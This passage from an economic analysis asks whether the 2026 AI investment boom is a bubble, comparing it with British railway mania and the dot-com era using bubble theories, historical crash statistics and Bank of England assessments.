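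Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes a longer cycle. Investors rush into a new technology and build too much, a crash follows, and then other businesses put the cheap infrastructure to wide use for decades. Britain's railways fit this pattern well, since their revenue doubled between 1850 and 1860. Applied to AI, the theory predicts a crash and then the largest gains, most of which would go to companies that use the models. But Perez bases the theory on only five technological revolutions, and it doesn't predict when the crash would come.

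William Quinn and John Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020) compares a bubble to a fire that needs three things: assets that are easy to trade, plentiful money and credit, and people who buy in order to resell. A new technology or a government policy provides the spark. British railways had all of these. Buyers put down a small deposit on a share and paid the rest later, and the Bank of England had cut interest rates in the early 1840s, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*.

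AI labs did not meet the first condition until 2026, because ordinary investors could not easily buy their shares. The SpaceX and Anthropic listings changed that. Speculation has also grown. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a large rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares and rapid growth in funds that let small investors do the same. But borrowing has become more expensive during 2026, which on this theory makes a bubble harder to sustain.

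Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared dozens of technologies, some with bubbles and some without, for *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew who would profit from the technology, when investors could buy "pure-play" companies that depended on it entirely, when many of the buyers were novices, and when a simple story made success sound inevitable. Anthropic is a pure play, unlike Google and Microsoft. A reader of Bernstein and Cummings' article similarly argued that the technology giants can absorb a failed bet on AI but Anthropic cannot. The theory would therefore predict a higher risk of a bubble after the listings of 2026 than before them, when most people who wanted to bet on AI had to buy a giant with other sources of profit.

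### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

Stories about famous bubbles leave out the industries whose shares rose just as fast and kept rising. Greenwood and colleagues therefore searched American stock prices from 1928 to 2012 for every industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, of which 21 crashed, defined as a fall of at least 40 percent from any point within the next two years.

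The risk increases steeply with the size of the rise:

| Two-year rise of at least | Cases | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

For comparison, an industry picked at random had a 14 percent chance of a crash in any two years.

Fama is still right about the average return. Two years after doubling, the 21 industries that crashed were down 42 percent and the other 19 were up 46 percent, so the average across all 40 was about zero. An investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided the crashes but also missed the gains. Software stocks, for example, doubled in the late 1970s and rose another 128 percent over the next two years.

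Timing is hard even for someone who picks the right industry. The 21 industries that crashed kept rising for about six more months before they did, by 30 percent on average. An investor who bet $100 against software when the method flagged it in March 1999 would have been down $59 eleven months later, when prices peaked. Software shares were 36 percent below their March 1999 price after two years, but many investors would have run out of money or patience before the bet paid off.

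A price rise was also more likely to end in a crash if prices became more volatile, the rise accelerated, the youngest companies' shares rose most, or many companies in the industry issued new shares. In the American data, fast sales growth did not help predict which rises would crash, so an AI investor cannot take much comfort from revenue alone.

The study's 40 cases provide less evidence than 40 separate booms would, because four are industries from the boom of 1928 and 1929 and four are industries from the boom of the late 1990s. Results were similar in a second sample from other countries, where half of 107 cases ended in a crash, but many of those cases also came from the same booms as one another.

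The method cannot yet be applied directly to AI labs because it needs at least ten listed companies and two years of prices, and Anthropic had been trading for about two weeks by early December. Two of the warning signs are still visible. Anthropic's shares swung by more than 60 percent in those two weeks, and Anthropic and SpaceX together raised about $180 billion by selling shares within six months. But two companies are too few to represent an industry, and newly listed shares are often volatile.

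### How AI compares

Sources for the AI column include Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) for debt and a note by AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce, for concentration.

| | British railways, 1840s | Internet and telecom, 1995–2002 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | Doubled from 1845 to 1850 | Traffic doubled about once a year, but many startups sold little | Anthropic's more than tripled between the first and third quarters |
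| Profit | Good on old lines, poor on new ones | Good at equipment makers until 2000, rare among startups | High at chipmakers, near zero at Anthropic, large losses at OpenAI |
| Debt | Limited, as most capital came from shares | Heavy, some of it owed to suppliers | Over $305 billion of AI bonds in 2026 from the largest technology firms |
| Life of the main asset | Decades | Decades for fiber | About five or six years in most companies' accounts |
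| Unused capacity | Revenue per mile fell 27% | Over 97% of fiber | Little, as labs report shortages |
| Concentration | Hundreds of companies | Hundreds of companies | Five firms made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500 in October 2025 |
| Fall in share prices | 64% | 78% | Nothing close to this so far |

The table's row on unused capacity is the best argument against calling AI a bubble. Telecom companies built capacity for traffic that did not exist, while Anthropic paid extra in the third quarter of 2026 for computing it needed immediately. Anthropic also charges customers several times what it costs to answer their queries, a margin Pets.com never had.

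Yet a shortage during a boom is weak evidence about the years after it. British railways were busy in 1845, earning more revenue per mile than in either of the two previous years, and the surplus appeared only as the new lines opened. Labs have likewise ordered far more computing for 2028 than they use today. Better software could also create a surplus, much as sending multiple colors of light through a fiber multiplied its capacity. The cost of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. If customers' use of it grew only tenfold a year, their total spending on it would fall by 23 percent annually. So far customers have moved to newer, more expensive models, and the forecasts behind the computing contracts hold only if they continue to do so.

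Chips age much faster than track or fiber, which changes who loses and who gains. To recover $100 of cost, an owner needs $2 a year from track that lasts 50 years, $4 from fiber that lasts 25, and $20 from a chip that lasts five, so a disappointing year does more damage to a chip's owner. Revenue per mile on British railways took eleven years to recover, and a chip bought today would be worthless long before that. Later owners of a failed lab's assets would get buildings, power connections and research, but little useful hardware, so an AI crash might not leave behind the cheap infrastructure Perez describes. But a surplus of chips would not last long either, because if companies stopped buying, about a fifth of the capacity would wear out or become obsolete each year.

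The debt row has changed the most. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought that the AI boom might end in a crash like that of 2000 but was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for it with debt. That view was reasonable then but is much less so now. Bond sales for AI by the largest technology firms will more than double in 2026, and the Bank of England puts those firms' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) puts AI debt issued by October at about $450 billion, but it probably counts more kinds of borrower.

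### What central banks and economists think

The Bank of England has published the most regular assessments. Its *All chips in!* (October 2025) noted that some measures of American share prices were close to their dot-com peak but that a transformed economy might justify them. Its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited estimates that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure in five years. The July 2026 edition credited part of the rise in AI shares to good earnings but warned that investors were borrowing more and depending on fewer companies.

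The July report also called the pace of investment historically unprecedented. That may be true in dollars, but not in relation to the economy. Even if companies spent all of it in the United States, five trillion dollars over five years would be about 3 percent of American GDP a year, while spending on British railways was 7.3 percent of Britain's GDP in 1847.

The Bank of England's latest *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) raises more concern about financing, which it describes as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that trouble at one borrower could spread to many lenders. The Bank does not forecast a crash, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, also credits AI investment with helping the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*.

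Economists disagree about whether Anthropic's price is justified. Bernstein and Cummings found its prospectus impressive but still thought the price looked like a bubble. The revenue they say Anthropic needs in 2031 is more than 14 times what Google earned five years after its own listing, adjusted for inflation. Damodaran used the same prospectus and valued the company at close to the offer price. They disagree more about how much revenue AI can bring in during the 2030s than about the present, and evidence from earlier bubbles can't settle that question.

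Investors reacted nervously to all kinds of news in November. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent on November 5 after American voters backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week of Anthropic's listing, though prices later partly recovered.

Bernstein and Cummings expect any real decline to be gradual, as Anthropic misses its revenue targets for several quarters and investors lower their estimates for other AI companies too. British railway shares did fall slowly, over more than four years, but American industries have usually fallen faster. In 17 of the 21 crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, the industry lost at least a fifth of its value in a single month.
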